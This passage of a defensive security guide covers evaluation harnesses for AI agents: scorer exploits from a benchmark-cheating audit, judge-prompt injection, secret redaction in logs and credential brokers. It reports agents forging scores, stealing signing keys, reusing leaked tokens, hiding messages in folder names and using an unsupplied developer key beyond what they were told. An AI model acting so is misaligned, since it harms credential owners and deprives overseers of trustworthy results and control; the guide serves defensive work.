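The email assistant described earlier would break several of these rules, because its mail tool runs in the orchestrator, which also holds the model key and the mailbox token. A safer design would put the mail tool in a separate container with its own token, and let the agent request only a few actions, such as reading new messages or replying to a test account.

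This design takes more work than a single container because the developer has to write several interfaces and keep them secure. A mistake in any of them can reopen a route to the host. The paper reports no test of the complete design, but the case for it is still strong because most of its parts close a route that the researchers used.

### What an attacker can still do

Even if the architecture works as intended, an attacker who controls the worker can read everything in it. An allowlist doesn't stop the attacker from sending this information out, because the target has to be on the list and the attacker owns the target. Testers should keep the results of other tests out of the worker, along with any client password that the current task doesn't need.

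The attacker can also use the worker to attack anything else on the allowlist. If the test covers a company's whole network and the attacker controls one machine in it, they may be able to reach all the others through the worker. The tester can reduce this risk by using a separate worker for each group of machines and putting only those machines on its allowlist.

False results are harder to prevent. The worker produces the evidence for the final report, so an attacker can hide or invent a weakness, and the client may then leave a compromised server running. Important findings need a second check from a clean machine. The attacker can also waste the tester's money, as Mantis did with its endless folders, and a spending limit on each run would cap the loss.

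The attacker could still escape a container through a kernel flaw. The architecture doesn't depend on containers, so a tester who expects a skilled opponent can use virtual machines instead.

Soft persistence is still an open problem, according to the audit. A person can approve each new skill an agent tries to save, because agents rarely save skills, but they write to memory far too often for anyone to review every entry. The researchers know of no automatic check that can reliably replace human judgement. They suggest carrying as little memory as possible from one job to the next, though the agent then loses some of what it learned from earlier tests.

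## Scoring code that runs what the agent leaves behind

An agent can reach the tester's machine even after it has stopped running, because the harness processes what it left behind. When the email assistant finishes, the harness on the laptop reads the assistant's summary, runs the assistant's unpacking script on a few sample files, extracts the results and builds a web page for the tester. The assistant wrote this material, and some of it may come word for word from a hostile email. Even if nothing escaped the container during the run, the harness then copies this material to the laptop, which holds the model key and the mailbox token.

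### An audit of ten benchmarks

Much of the evidence about unsafe scorers comes from research on cheating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways to get full marks on a benchmark without doing the tasks. They used it on ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other agent work.

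The coding agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps the points where material from a tested agent enters the scorer. It then looks for eight classes of flaw, aided by programs that search code for risky patterns. Finally, it writes and runs an attack. The attack must start the benchmark the official way, without changing its code beforehand, and use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

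BenchJack reported 219 flaws, and its attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, they succeeded on 300 of 903 tasks, all of one type. The scores are stronger evidence than the count of flaws, because the coding agent itself decided what counted as a flaw.

Wang and colleagues did not show that models use these attacks in normal runs, and they acknowledge that some might be hard for a model to devise. But benchmark code is usually public, so a person could devise an attack in advance and hide it in something the agent will copy into its answer. Models also look into scorers without being prompted, as OpenAI's agents did during the ExploitGym runs.

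Only some of the eight classes threaten the tester's machine:

| Flaw class | Danger to the tester's machine |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | Only if that environment is the tester's machine |
| The agent can reach the answers | Usually none |
| The scorer runs text or files from the agent as code | Direct, if the scorer runs on that machine |
| The agent's text can instruct a model that acts as judge | Only if the judge has tools |
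| The scorer accepts loosely matching text | None |
| The scoring logic has gaps | None |
| The scorer believes results that the agent could forge | None from the forgery itself |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Serious once hostile code is running |

SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, runs its tests in a container that includes the agent's changes. BenchJack added a short configuration file that the test program loads automatically, and the file marked every test as passed. All 500 scores were wrong, but the host was unharmed because the file ran only in the container. Such a file would be more dangerous if a tester copied the agent's changes to a laptop and ran the tests there to check the result.

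One AgentBench scorer ran the agent's answer as code with Python's `eval` function. BenchJack used this to replace the function that compares answers, so every later answer passed. The container also ran as root (the administrator account) and had access to the Docker socket. Wang and colleagues only changed scores, but the socket would have given an attacker control of the host, as it did in PentAGI.

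OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, ran its agent inside a virtual machine and its scorer outside it. The scorer read a desktop setting from the virtual machine and ran the returned text as code. The agent could control that text, so it could run its own code on the scoring machine without exploiting a flaw in the virtual machine.

A flaw that lets an agent cheat can also expose the host. In WebArena, which tests web browsing, the agent's browser could open files on the machine running the benchmark. BenchJack used this access to read the answers, but the same access might have exposed a file of keys.

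### Running an answer and reading an answer

Suppose the email assistant has to report how many meetings are in Tuesday's calendar, and the right number is three. A scorer could check the answer in either of these ways:

```python
eval(answer) == {"meetings": 3}         # runs the answer as code
json.loads(answer) == {"meetings": 3}   # reads the answer as data
```

Both scorers accept the answer `{"meetings": 3}`. If the assistant writes `{"meetings": 1 + 2}` instead, the first scorer computes the sum and accepts it. The second stops with an error because JSON, a common text format for data, can't express a sum. The sum is harmless, but the first scorer would also have run code that opened a file or started a program.

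The second scorer should also check the answer against a fixed format, here a single field called "meetings" containing a whole number from 0 to 50. It should reject any answer longer than, say, 100 characters before parsing it, since a huge or deeply nested answer can exhaust the parser. If the answer fails a check, the scorer should record a failure and never fall back on `eval`. AgentBench's repaired scorer similarly accepts only plain Python values of up to 100 kilobytes.

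Testers can quickly check their own harness by submitting the sum wherever the scorer expects a number. If the scorer accepts it as three, it is probably running answers as code. Rejection is weaker evidence that the harness is safe, because the scorer may still run code from another field or file.

Some developers still run the agent's code but restrict what it can do. This has failed repeatedly. NetArena, a benchmark of network management, denied the code access to dangerous functions but still ran it inside the scorer. BenchJack got around this by altering a software library that the scorer also used, and passed 3,487 of 5,030 tasks.

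Agenta, a platform for developing and evaluating language-model applications, ran users' scoring code in a restricted form of Python. NVD's *CVE-2026-27952 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the code could escape these restrictions through a numerical library Agenta had approved. The attacker had to be logged in, so a tested agent could not have exploited the flaw just by giving an answer. In Langroid, a framework for building agents, the hostile code could come from the model. Debian's *CVE-2026-54769* reports that Langroid's restrictions left all of Python's built-in functions available.

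OpenAI warned about running model-written programs in 2021, when it released HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a harness scores by running the model's solutions. OpenAI published the code with the line that runs the solutions commented out. A comment told users to read a warning and set up a proper sandbox before enabling it. The code also disabled some destructive functions, but its comments said this was not a sandbox. The warning reached anyone who installed the original code, but not people who received a copy with the line already enabled.

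### Files that run code when a program loads them

Some file formats can carry instructions as well as data. The best-known example is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code that its author put there. The original scorer for one task in SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding skills, loaded a pickle file that the agent had produced. The repaired scorer ignores that file and compares a plain-text version of the answer.

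Testers face the same problem with models and prompts they download. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library for testing how well machine-learning models withstand attack. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* reports that one of the toolbox's components loaded model files without the setting that blocks pickle's executable content. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* reports that the toolbox also ran two of the user's text settings as code.

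OSV's *CVE-2026-45134* concerns LangSmith, a service for testing and monitoring language-model applications. Its software could fetch prompts that contained saved objects, and it treated a stranger's public prompt the same as one from the user's own organisation.

A plain-text file is safe only if the program reading it treats the contents as text. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) shows this with Autolabel, a dataset-labelling tool that passed cells from a CSV file (a table saved as plain text) to `eval`, which runs text as code. In September 2026 HiddenLayer reported a similar problem in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models. A model's settings file could name code for MLflow to load, and MLflow didn't check whether it was trustworthy.

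Harnesses should therefore accept results only in formats such as JSON or plain text, and refuse pickle files. If a test needs model files, the loader should accept only the numerical weights. Archives are also a risk, because a badly written unpacking program can put files outside the folder the tester chose. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning work, now rejects archives that contain links or paths leading out of that folder.

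### A separate machine for scoring

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a 30-question checklist for benchmark developers. The first item is to run the scorer outside the agent's container or virtual machine. This makes it harder for the agent to forge results, but it can make the host less safe. If the tester moves the scorer from the container to their laptop, any hostile code it runs is no longer confined to the container and runs on the same machine as the tester's keys.

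The harness can avoid this trade-off by creating a temporary third machine for scoring. For the email test, the harness first stops the assistant's container, so that no leftover process can change the files. It then copies out only the files it expects, up to a size limit, without opening them. The scoring machine gets those copies and the scoring scripts as read-only folders, plus one empty folder for its output. It has no keys or network access. When it finishes, the harness reads one small result, checks its format and deletes the machine.

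The read-only setting has to be combined with the fresh machine. In Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agent had root access to the container where the tests ran. Even after repairs, BenchJack could replace the system program that ran the test script. Protecting the script alone would not have helped, so the tests also needed a fresh machine with clean system programs.

Scoring on a fresh machine protects the tester's laptop, but if the test runs a program that the agent wrote, that program can interfere with other software on the scoring machine and forge the score. To protect the score as well, the harness can run the program on one disposable machine and, on another, compare its output with the answers.

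The evidence for separating the agent from the scorer is fairly strong, though it concerns cheating rather than attacks on the host. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair all ten benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the old attacks failed, but on six benchmarks new attacks succeeded at least half as often as the original ones had. The best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the scorer's input came from a process, account or container outside the agent's control.

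The repairs to SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, included a read-only workspace, a separate output folder and a closed network. BenchJack's success rate fell to 23% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80% on the repaired SWE-bench Verified. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the rate below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks.

A repair can protect the host without stopping the cheating. OSWorld's first round of repairs replaced `eval` with a parser, which closed that route to the scoring machine, but BenchJack still passed 29 of 369 tasks by exploiting a gap in the scoring rules. A team short of time should fix code execution and excess permissions first.

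Deleting a scoring machine removes whatever the agent did to it, but a new machine built from the same outdated software has the same flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of sandbox engines usually released fixes around the time a flaw became public, while some products built on those engines lagged by more than a year. Testers should therefore check which version of the engine is installed by the product they use.

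Audits of scorers also need a separate machine because they run real attacks. The main text of the BenchJack paper says its coding agent runs in a Docker sandbox, but an appendix says the sandbox was off and the audit ran on an isolated machine. The isolated machine is safer because some of the flaws under study could give an attacker control of Docker.

### Transcript viewers and model judges

A tester who only reads the results can still be at risk. If the harness shows a transcript as a web page and the browser interprets the agent's text as HTML, the text can load an image from an attacker's server, disguise a link or run a script. The script may be able to read other transcripts or use the tester's login.

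In August 2026, HiddenLayer reported a flaw of this type in Netron, a program for viewing model files. An attacker could use names inside a file to hide parts of the model from the person inspecting it, scan for open network ports, or exploit a known browser flaw to take over the machine.

Attackers can also exploit automated browsers. The red-teaming scanner ai-scanner let an attacker inject code through the component that controls its browser, according to *CVE-2026-41512* (2026), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws.

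NVIDIA advises applications to limit where images can come from, show the full address of each link and remove active content from a model's output. It treats disabling active content altogether as a last resort, but transcript viewers should do this by default, because a tester reading a log rarely needs working links or images. In a terminal, the viewer should also print control codes as visible characters, because they can otherwise move the cursor or conceal lines. If the tester needs to see a page as the agent saw it, a disposable machine can open it and return a screenshot.

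Sometimes the judge that scores the agent is another model. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the full record of an agent's actions instead of its final reply alone, so the judge also reads the attacker's text. In WebArena, the harness pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt, so the answer could include instructions to mark it correct. A judge that can run commands or open files is a second agent for the attacker to hijack, and it may be running in the same environment as the tester's keys, whereas the most a judge without tools can do is return a wrong score. The judge should therefore have no tools, and the harness should accept only a verdict in a fixed format.

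### Fixes for published vulnerabilities

The advisories give these details for installed copies. Testers may use Langroid to build agents or Netron to inspect models, though neither is an evaluation tool.

| Tool | Source of the hostile content | Versions | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenta | A logged-in user's scoring code | Fixed in 0.48.1; versions from 0.60 no longer use the restricted Python | NVD |
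| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Text settings | Affected up to 1.20.1 | NVD |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Model files | Affected up to 1.20.1 | Debian |
| LangSmith | Prompts from a public library | Fixed in 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript | OSV |
| ai-scanner | Code injected through browser control | Fixed in 1.4.1 | MITRE |
| Langroid | Expressions written by a model | Fixed in 0.65.2 | Debian |
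| Netron | Names inside model files | Affected up to 9.1.2 | HiddenLayer |

A tool's absence from such a list is weak evidence that it is safe, because some developers don't count this behaviour as a vulnerability. Promptfoo describes its open-source tool as "a local eval runner, not a sandbox for adversarial eval content". Its policy makes users responsible for the consequences of running a hostile dataset or feeding a model's output back into a field that the tool evaluates as code. Promptfoo would count it as a vulnerability if content bypassed a protection the tool claims to provide. This policy is reasonable, but red teams deliberately handle hostile content, so they have to provide the isolation themselves.

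## Secrets in logs, transcripts and leftover files

The harness can delete the worker and the scoring machine after a run, but it keeps the record, which usually contains much more than a score. *AgentXploit* (2026), a system that attacks agents to find their security flaws, saves the model's responses, its tool calls, the scorer's verdicts, token counts and the reason each run stopped. Testers who are debugging often record request headers and network traffic as well.

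For the email assistant, keys and personal data could enter the record of one morning's run in these ways:

| Record | How a key gets in | How personal data gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and model output | The tester pastes a password into the instructions, or the assistant repeats a token it has read | The assistant quotes emails in its summary |
| Environment variables | A start-up report lists the model key and the mailbox token | The home folder's path includes the tester's name |
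| Request headers | The mail tool sends its token with every request | Some headers name the account |
| Tool results | A failed request comes back with the token in it | The mail tool returns the full text of each message |
| Screenshots | A settings page displays a password | The inbox shows names and subject lines unrelated to the test |
| Network captures | A gateway has decrypted the traffic and saved the login headers | The capture includes messages and attachments |

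The last row describes a side effect of a safety measure. A gateway that decrypts traffic to block uploads also handles every login in readable form, so its logs need more protection than an ordinary traffic capture. The mailbox is another source of credentials, since password-reset links and one-time codes arrive by email and won't be on the tester's list of keys.

Agents also move sensitive data around without being attacked. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise with Korea's institute, in which agents did routine work with tools such as email, calendars and databases. In the Singapore runs, the best of three models met every data-handling condition in 57% of runs and the worst in 14%, even with written rules about what to share. A key that starts in one file can therefore turn up in an email or a calendar entry,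 and a tester who cleans only the original file will miss the copy.

The two institutes used simulated tools and realistic test data, because agents tended to notice obviously fake details and assume the scenario was artificial. Using an invented mailbox is also the simplest way to prevent leaks in the email test, since it contains no messages from real people.

### Debug output

The best measurements of how credentials reach transcripts come from research on skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of a public marketplace. They filtered the sample to 3,156 candidates and ran each in a container containing fake keys. Each skill's keys had a unique marker, so the researchers could trace a leak to the skill responsible.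 They found 437 skills that leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 that were malicious.

Debug output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 careless faults, or 73.5%. Developers had printed tokens while building a skill and published it without removing the code that printed them. In an ordinary program, this output mostly appears on the user's own screen. An agent framework adds it to the model's conversation, so the token can reach the model's provider and the transcript, and instructions on a hostile web page can later cause the agent to reveal it. One skill for Google's office tools printed both an access token and the refresh token that can obtain new ones.

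Another 110 faults fell into a category that includes passing credentials as command-line arguments. Other programs on the machine can read these arguments, and a framework may log them. One skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every user of the machine could open.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found a much lower rate of leaks in a different registry. They scanned the code of all 48,682 skills and flagged 433 that seemed to print a credential. A manual check confirmed 22. They also checked a random 100 of the 2,075 weaker matches and found six real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group. The confirmed and estimated leaks add up to roughly 0.3% of the registry, compared with 2.1% of the skills that Chen and colleagues tested.

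Differences in method probably explain part of this gap. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which exposes secrets that exist only at run time, and their category seems to include less sensitive values such as user IDs, while Li and colleagues counted only genuine secrets. Even at the lower rate, a team that loads 300 randomly chosen skills has about a 60% chance of including at least one that prints a real secret. Testers should turn off debug output in the tools they control and assume that anything else a tool prints will reach the transcript.

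### Credentials left for a later run

Agents can also leave secrets in files that remain after a run. On 13 July, during the wider sequence of events at OpenAI, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with that key can make valid new tokens. OpenAI reports that earlier agents left signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in.

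On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found these files. The key was encrypted, but the means to decrypt it was in the same cache. The agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted, so they did not need to repeat the original break-in.

Agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site, so deleting the cache would not have solved the problem. OpenAI had to replace the key on the server to invalidate tokens signed with the stolen one. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the theft when the second run started, so cleaning up only after discovering an incident would have been too late. Testers need to replace signing keys and other shared credentials routinely between batches of runs. They should also limit how long tokens last. On 9 July, agents obtained Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year, though later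 attempts to gain administrator rights failed.

According to NeuralTrust, an agent in UK AISI's test opened a GitHub account and put the account's access token in a public Gist, a page for sharing text snippets, while setting up a way to send remote commands. Agents in other runs found the token and used the account. Some thought it belonged to a competitor in the same challenge, and some recognised another instance of themselves. UK AISI adds that one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files.

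One of the later agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different developer. OpenAI reports that the agent used the abandoned token to check whether a machine in the exercise was fetching updates from GitHub or a similar service. It also tried to recover accounts and get around request limits. Because the token still worked, the agent didn't need to break into GitHub to do any of this.

UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Removing a token prevents new agents from finding it, but an agent that has already copied the token can keep using it until somebody revokes it or closes the account. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in published code, where credentials that developers had removed from 107 repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

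Clean-up must therefore revoke credentials as well as delete files. Revocation should come first, because it stops further use without destroying evidence. The team then copies the files it needs for the investigation, deletes the originals and tries each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. Clean-up has to cover credentials that agents created or found, as well as those the tester issued. If a credential belongs to someone else, the tester has to tell its owner or the service and let them revoke it and check that it no longer works.

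Ordinary leftover files can also affect a later test. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that started in a new working folder but shared a version-control database with earlier runs. The agent used the database to read old logs and another agent's unfinished solution. In two other runs, agents saved notes addressed to "future runs on this repo", which had no effect only because the harness never reused a folder name. The researchers redesigned the harness and excluded the contaminated runs from their results. A new folder provides a clean environment only if the agent cannot reach shared history or long-term memory.

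### Why investigators need the full transcript

To find the credentials that an agent created, a tester has to read the record of what the agent did. Investigators also needed detailed records to reconstruct the incidents of 2026. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. UK AISI combined automated scanning with manual reading of its own runs. The outside reviewers at OpenAI worked with unredacted transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

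After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, agents passed messages in folder names. Leaving folder names and request paths out of logs is reasonable because they sometimes contain tokens, but here it would have lost those messages.

But the same records can contain the victims' secrets. The transcripts of Claude Opus 4.7's attacks, for example, would normally include any credentials and data its commands returned. At OpenAI, investigators had to preserve and search a message board that held live Hugging Face credentials. Each copy made for an investigator could also be stolen.

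A harness can reduce this conflict by saving two versions of the record. Most staff use a redacted working copy, and a few named investigators can open a complete copy in separate encrypted storage.

### Replacing secrets before the log is written

The harness should redact the working copy before writing it to disk. If it saves the unredacted text first and cleans it later, a backup program or shared drive may already have copied the original.

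The simplest way to find secrets in logs is exact-match scanning. At the start of a run, the harness loads a list of the credentials it has issued, then searches every outgoing log entry for those strings. This produces almost no false alarms with long random keys, but it can't find a victim's password or a token the agent created.

Pattern scanning looks for strings in a known format. Many Amazon access keys start with "AKIA", for example, and private keys often have a standard first line. Scanning can find credentials the tester has never seen, if they have a recognisable format, but it can also remove harmless text. Li and colleagues' scanner flagged about 20 skills for every confirmed leak because it mistook harmless text, such as host names, file paths and already masked previews, for secrets. Their scanner read program code, so its error rate doesn't apply directly to logs, but a log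 scanner that makes the same mistakes will delete the addresses and paths an investigator needs.

The harness shouldn't replace every secret with the same word, such as "REDACTED", because investigators would no longer be able to tell whether two runs used the same credential. A keyed hash solves this. It is a calculation that turns the secret and a separate key into a fixed-length label:

label = first 12 characters of HMAC-SHA256(redaction key, secret)

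HMAC-SHA256 is a standard keyed hash, and the characters here are hexadecimal digits. The same secret always produces the same label, so the working log might contain these entries:

```text
run 12   created a token        [secret:4be1907cd2a6]
run 40   logged in to GitHub    [secret:4be1907cd2a6]
```

If the team replaces each secret in the logs with a keyed hash, an investigator can see that run 40 reused run 12's token without seeing the token. An ordinary hash would also show the match, but an attacker could recover some secrets by hashing guesses and comparing the results. A six-digit login code, for example, has only a million possible values, which a laptop can hash almost instantly. With a keyed hash, the attacker also needs the key, which the team must store away from the logs.

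The label can't be too short, or different secrets may share one. Six hexadecimal digits allow about 16.8 million labels, so among 10,000 different secrets, about three pairs would share a label by chance. With 12 digits, the expected number of such pairs is about 0.0000002.

The harness should also remove the tester's own keys from tool results before the agent reads them, because the agent never needs to see credentials such as the mailbox token that its mail tool uses. Redacting other content from tool results can spoil the test. If the exercise includes a planted password for the agent to find, the harness has to leave it in the conversation and replace it only in the working log.

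### Keys that a scanner misses

Suppose the mailbox token is `tok-test-4821-meadow`. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, turns it into:

`dG9rLXRlc3QtNDgyMS1tZWFkb3c=`

If a token has been encoded in Base64, a scanner that searches for the exact token or for the pattern `tok-test-` won't find it, but anybody can decode it in a second. Base64 is common even when nobody is hiding anything. One widely used form of web login sends the user name and password this way, and Chen and colleagues describe a skill whose developer had stored a client secret in Base64.

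Adding the encoded token to the search list only partly helps, because Base64 converts three characters at a time and text before the token can change how it is encoded. The harness can decode likely Base64 strings and scan the decoded text. It should then calculate the label from the decoded secret, so that the plain and encoded versions get the same label.

An agent or a tool can also split a key across log entries. If one entry ends with `tok-test-4` and the next begins with `821-meadow`, neither contains the whole key. The harness can catch this by holding back the end of each entry until it has scanned that text together with the next entry. This doesn't help if the agent prints the halves an hour apart.

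All these methods would miss some real cases. OpenAI describes a run in which an agent received a response as an image and decoded it to recover credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage. In another run, an agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive and uploaded it in five parts. A text scanner can't read the image or the encrypted archive, and software that reads text in screenshots would not recover data hidden in the colours of individual pixels.

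A second model could look for secrets that don't fit a pattern, but it would make mistakes too. In Singapore AISI's runs, a model judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18% of the safety judgements they both made. Some of the judge's errors came from treating any access to sensitive data as a leak. A model may still be useful alongside the other scanners, since it could find secrets they miss.

Testers can check their redaction by planting a different fake key in each kind of record, then searching the saved files for it in plain, encoded and split form. This search covers only the forms they think of, but revoking every credential after the run limits the damage from any real keys left in the files, because services will no longer accept them. Personal data can't be revoked, so using invented mailboxes, limiting access and deleting files early matter more for protecting it.

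### Access and deletion dates

The machine that stores the complete copy should accept new records from the harness but not let the harness read or change old ones. The worker should have no access to that machine, because otherwise a later agent could read the logs, as the coding agent did. Anyone who opens a complete transcript should use their own account and give a reason, and the storage system should record the access. With these limits, an attacker who takes over the laptop during an email test would get the current run's records but not the older ones.

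Deciding when to delete records is harder. A short retention limit protects victims, but investigators often discover problems late. The first file an agent is known to have written to OpenAI's Artifactory dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert that started the main response. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a 90-day limit would have destroyed the transcript by then.

The limit should therefore depend on the risk of the test and the type of record. For hacking exercises with powerful models, a year is easier to justify than three months. For the email assistant, the team could delete message bodies and screenshots after a few weeks, and keep tool names, network destinations and keyed labels for longer. The team could still tell from these records that the assistant had contacted an outside address, though not always what it had sent.

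Deleting a record is unreliable because an old copy may survive in a backup. If the team encrypts each run's complete record with a separate key, it can make every copy unreadable by deleting that key when the record is due for deletion. This fails if the key is in the same backup as the record.

When an incident occurs, the team has to stop scheduled deletion for the affected runs, so it needs a way to do that without keeping everything else forever. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm writing about the Anthropic and UK AISI cases, notes that investigations ordinarily treat logs, communications, repository histories and audit trails as products of the conduct under review.

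### Hosted testing and tracing services

Many teams send their records to other companies. A tracing service collects prompts, responses and tool calls so developers can see where an agent went wrong. A hosted testing service may generate the attacks or score the results, and a judge model may run on its developer's servers. When a team tests the email assistant, any of these services could receive private messages from people who have never heard of the assistant.

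The team has to redact secrets before the data leaves its machines, because a service that hides them on its web page may still have received and stored the originals. The team can often send much less data. Finding a slow tool, for example, requires only the tool's name, the timing and any error code. A service that judges whether the assistant obeyed a hidden instruction needs more text, but not the request headers or unrelated emails.

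Before sending real content, the team should find out how long the service keeps it, which staff and subcontractors can read it, whether the company trains models on it, and whether deletion covers backups. It should also check what its own client software sends by default. If the answers aren't acceptable, the team can run the tracing tool itself or use a local model as judge. Hugging Face used a local model to analyse its attack logs, which shows that this can work even for a serious incident. With a local tool, however, the team has to secure the records itself.

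A hosted testing service usually needs credentials as well as data, because it has to log in to the agent it attacks. The team should give it a temporary token for a test account and revoke the token when the contract or the test ends. OpenAI said in August that it would review how its outside testers handle credentials, along with isolation, monitoring and incident notification. Developers have good reason to settle these arrangements before they give a contractor access to an unreleased model.

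### Publishing a transcript

Published transcripts let other researchers check a tester's report, but the tester can't withdraw the transcripts later. UK AISI's technical report therefore replaced names with consistent placeholders. In a sample reproduced by Willison, readers can see that one GitHub account praised code submitted by another and that a person warned the code was malicious, without learning who any of them are.

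Consistent placeholders don't make people anonymous if the transcript quotes their public comments, because a search for the exact words may lead to the original page. Before publishing, UK AISI reduced this risk by working with GitHub to remove the agent's material and notify affected users. Archived copies could still identify somebody, so paraphrasing is safer when the exact wording doesn't matter.

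Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report containing more than 100 direct extracts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers put paraphrased extracts in curly brackets and stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is much better than silent editing, but OpenAI could still redact any non-public information about its own incident, and readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what was important.

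In July, Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the run that published the malicious package. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, but was arranging for METR to have access to all of them. This approach is sensible when a transcript contains a victim's data, because an independent reviewer can check the whole record without making the victim's weaknesses public.

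Testers can publish their work more easily if they plan for it from the start. *RangeFactory* (2026), which describes a system for building simulated networks, uses only invented credentials and keeps the scorer's secrets out of the files it releases. Raw transcripts and attack material go through a security review, after which the researchers may redact or withhold them. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* published the logs of its discarded runs, so readers can check what the researchers excluded.

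Before release, the team should revoke every credential in the original transcript, including the redacted ones. Someone who did not prepare the redacted version should then try to identify the people and organisations in it. The team should create the published labels with a new redaction key, then delete the key so that nobody can use it to test guesses about a password or phone number.

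## Supplying credentials without letting the agent read them

Redaction and revocation limit the harm after a key has leaked. Testers can prevent many leaks by keeping real keys out of the worker. To do this, they have to find the keys that get in by accident, then give the agent another way to use the services it needs.

### How real keys get into a test

Many agent frameworks run add-on skills directly on the user's computer. Chen and colleagues explain that such a skill has every privilege of the program that loaded it, including access to keys nobody meant to give it. A container protects those keys only if the tester doesn't pass them into it, and a tester can easily do that by mistake in several ways.

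Programs often read keys from environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts. To check for exposed keys, the tester runs a script in the worker that lists the variables' names but not their values, then compares the list with the few variables the test needs. Deleting an unwanted variable from a running process isn't enough, because Linux keeps a readable record of the environment each process started with. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which evaluates a credential store called Corvic Security Vault, includes probes of both the current environment and this startup record.

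Sharing a home folder with the worker exposes the logins that command-line tools save there. NVIDIA's red team found tokens in settings files, saved command histories and code repositories. *Caging the Agents* (2026) audited healthcare agents and found keys in shell start-up files and in settings that every user of the machine could read. The tester should list every folder that the worker shares with the host, then search the usual locations from inside the worker. The Corvic probes check 12 such locations. UK AISI's *SandboxBench*, a set of containment tests, has ready-made challenges that hide secrets in environment variables and credential files. The search also has to cover old versions of code repositories, because deleted keys remain in the history.

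Testers also copy production settings so that the agent behaves as it would for customers, and the copy may include a database password or a live payment key. Before the run, the harness can query each service for the account a credential belongs to, and start only if that account is on a list of test accounts. If a service doesn't support this lookup, the tester can compare the credential's keyed hash with the keyed hashes of production credentials.

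Programs on a rented cloud machine may be able to get credentials even if no key is stored there. The machine can request temporary credentials from its provider's metadata service, at a fixed internal address, and any program on it may be able to do the same. Testers can check for this by making the request from the worker and confirming that it fails. Amazon's service has an older version that answers a simple request and a newer one that requires a session token first. The Corvic probes list the older version and Google's equivalent, so a tester on Amazon should try the newer one as well. The safest fix is to block the address and give the machine no cloud permissions.

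A saved browser session is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a key. The browser stores a cookie after login, and anyone with the cookie can often use the account without a password or a second factor. To check for saved sessions before the run, the tester opens each service's account page in the worker's browser and confirms that it shows a login form. Starting every run with an empty browser profile keeps old sessions from carrying over.

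The tester should repeat these checks before each run, because keys from earlier work can remain. In a test described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent couldn't find the credentials it had been using, and a team member suggested signing in again. The agent instead found a working Apple developer key in a hidden folder and used it to continue. No harm followed because the team had supplied the key, but a key the team had forgotten would have worked too.

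### A credential broker, step by step

Suppose the email assistant's script has to fetch messages from a mail provider's web interface. With a credential broker, the script can do so without ever holding the mailbox token:

1. Before the run, the harness gives the broker the real token and a list of what this run may do with it. The worker gets only a placeholder, and its network rules allow it to contact nothing except the broker.
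2. The script requests the morning's messages and puts the placeholder where the token would normally go.
3. The broker identifies the run and checks the destination, including the port and the path.
4. It checks the action. The run may read messages but not delete them. If the run may send mail only to test accounts, the broker also has to read the recipients' addresses.
5. It opens its own encrypted connection to the mail provider, replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request.
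6. It removes any copy of the token from the reply, along with any new tokens or login cookies, and returns the rest to the script.

```text
script to broker     GET /messages/today   token: placeholder-58c1
broker to provider   GET /messages/today   token: [real mailbox token]
```

If a check fails, the broker refuses the request. Like the gateway that blocks uploads, it has to decrypt the worker's traffic.

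Systems differ in how they carry out the exchange. Docker's sandboxes use a proxy on the host that overwrites the authentication header, whatever the agent put there. LangChain offers a similar proxy outside its sandboxes. The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a neighbouring container, where it also limits the rate and size of requests. In *CapSeal* (2026), the agent names the action it wants and the broker carries it out. This gives the tester tight control, but somebody has to define each action in advance.

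The last step matters even when the original token never appears in a reply. *CapSeal* requires that the agent never obtain anything equivalent to the secret, such as a reusable session token. If the agent logs in through a broker and gets back a session cookie, it can use that cookie to make requests without the broker.

### What a broker can't prevent

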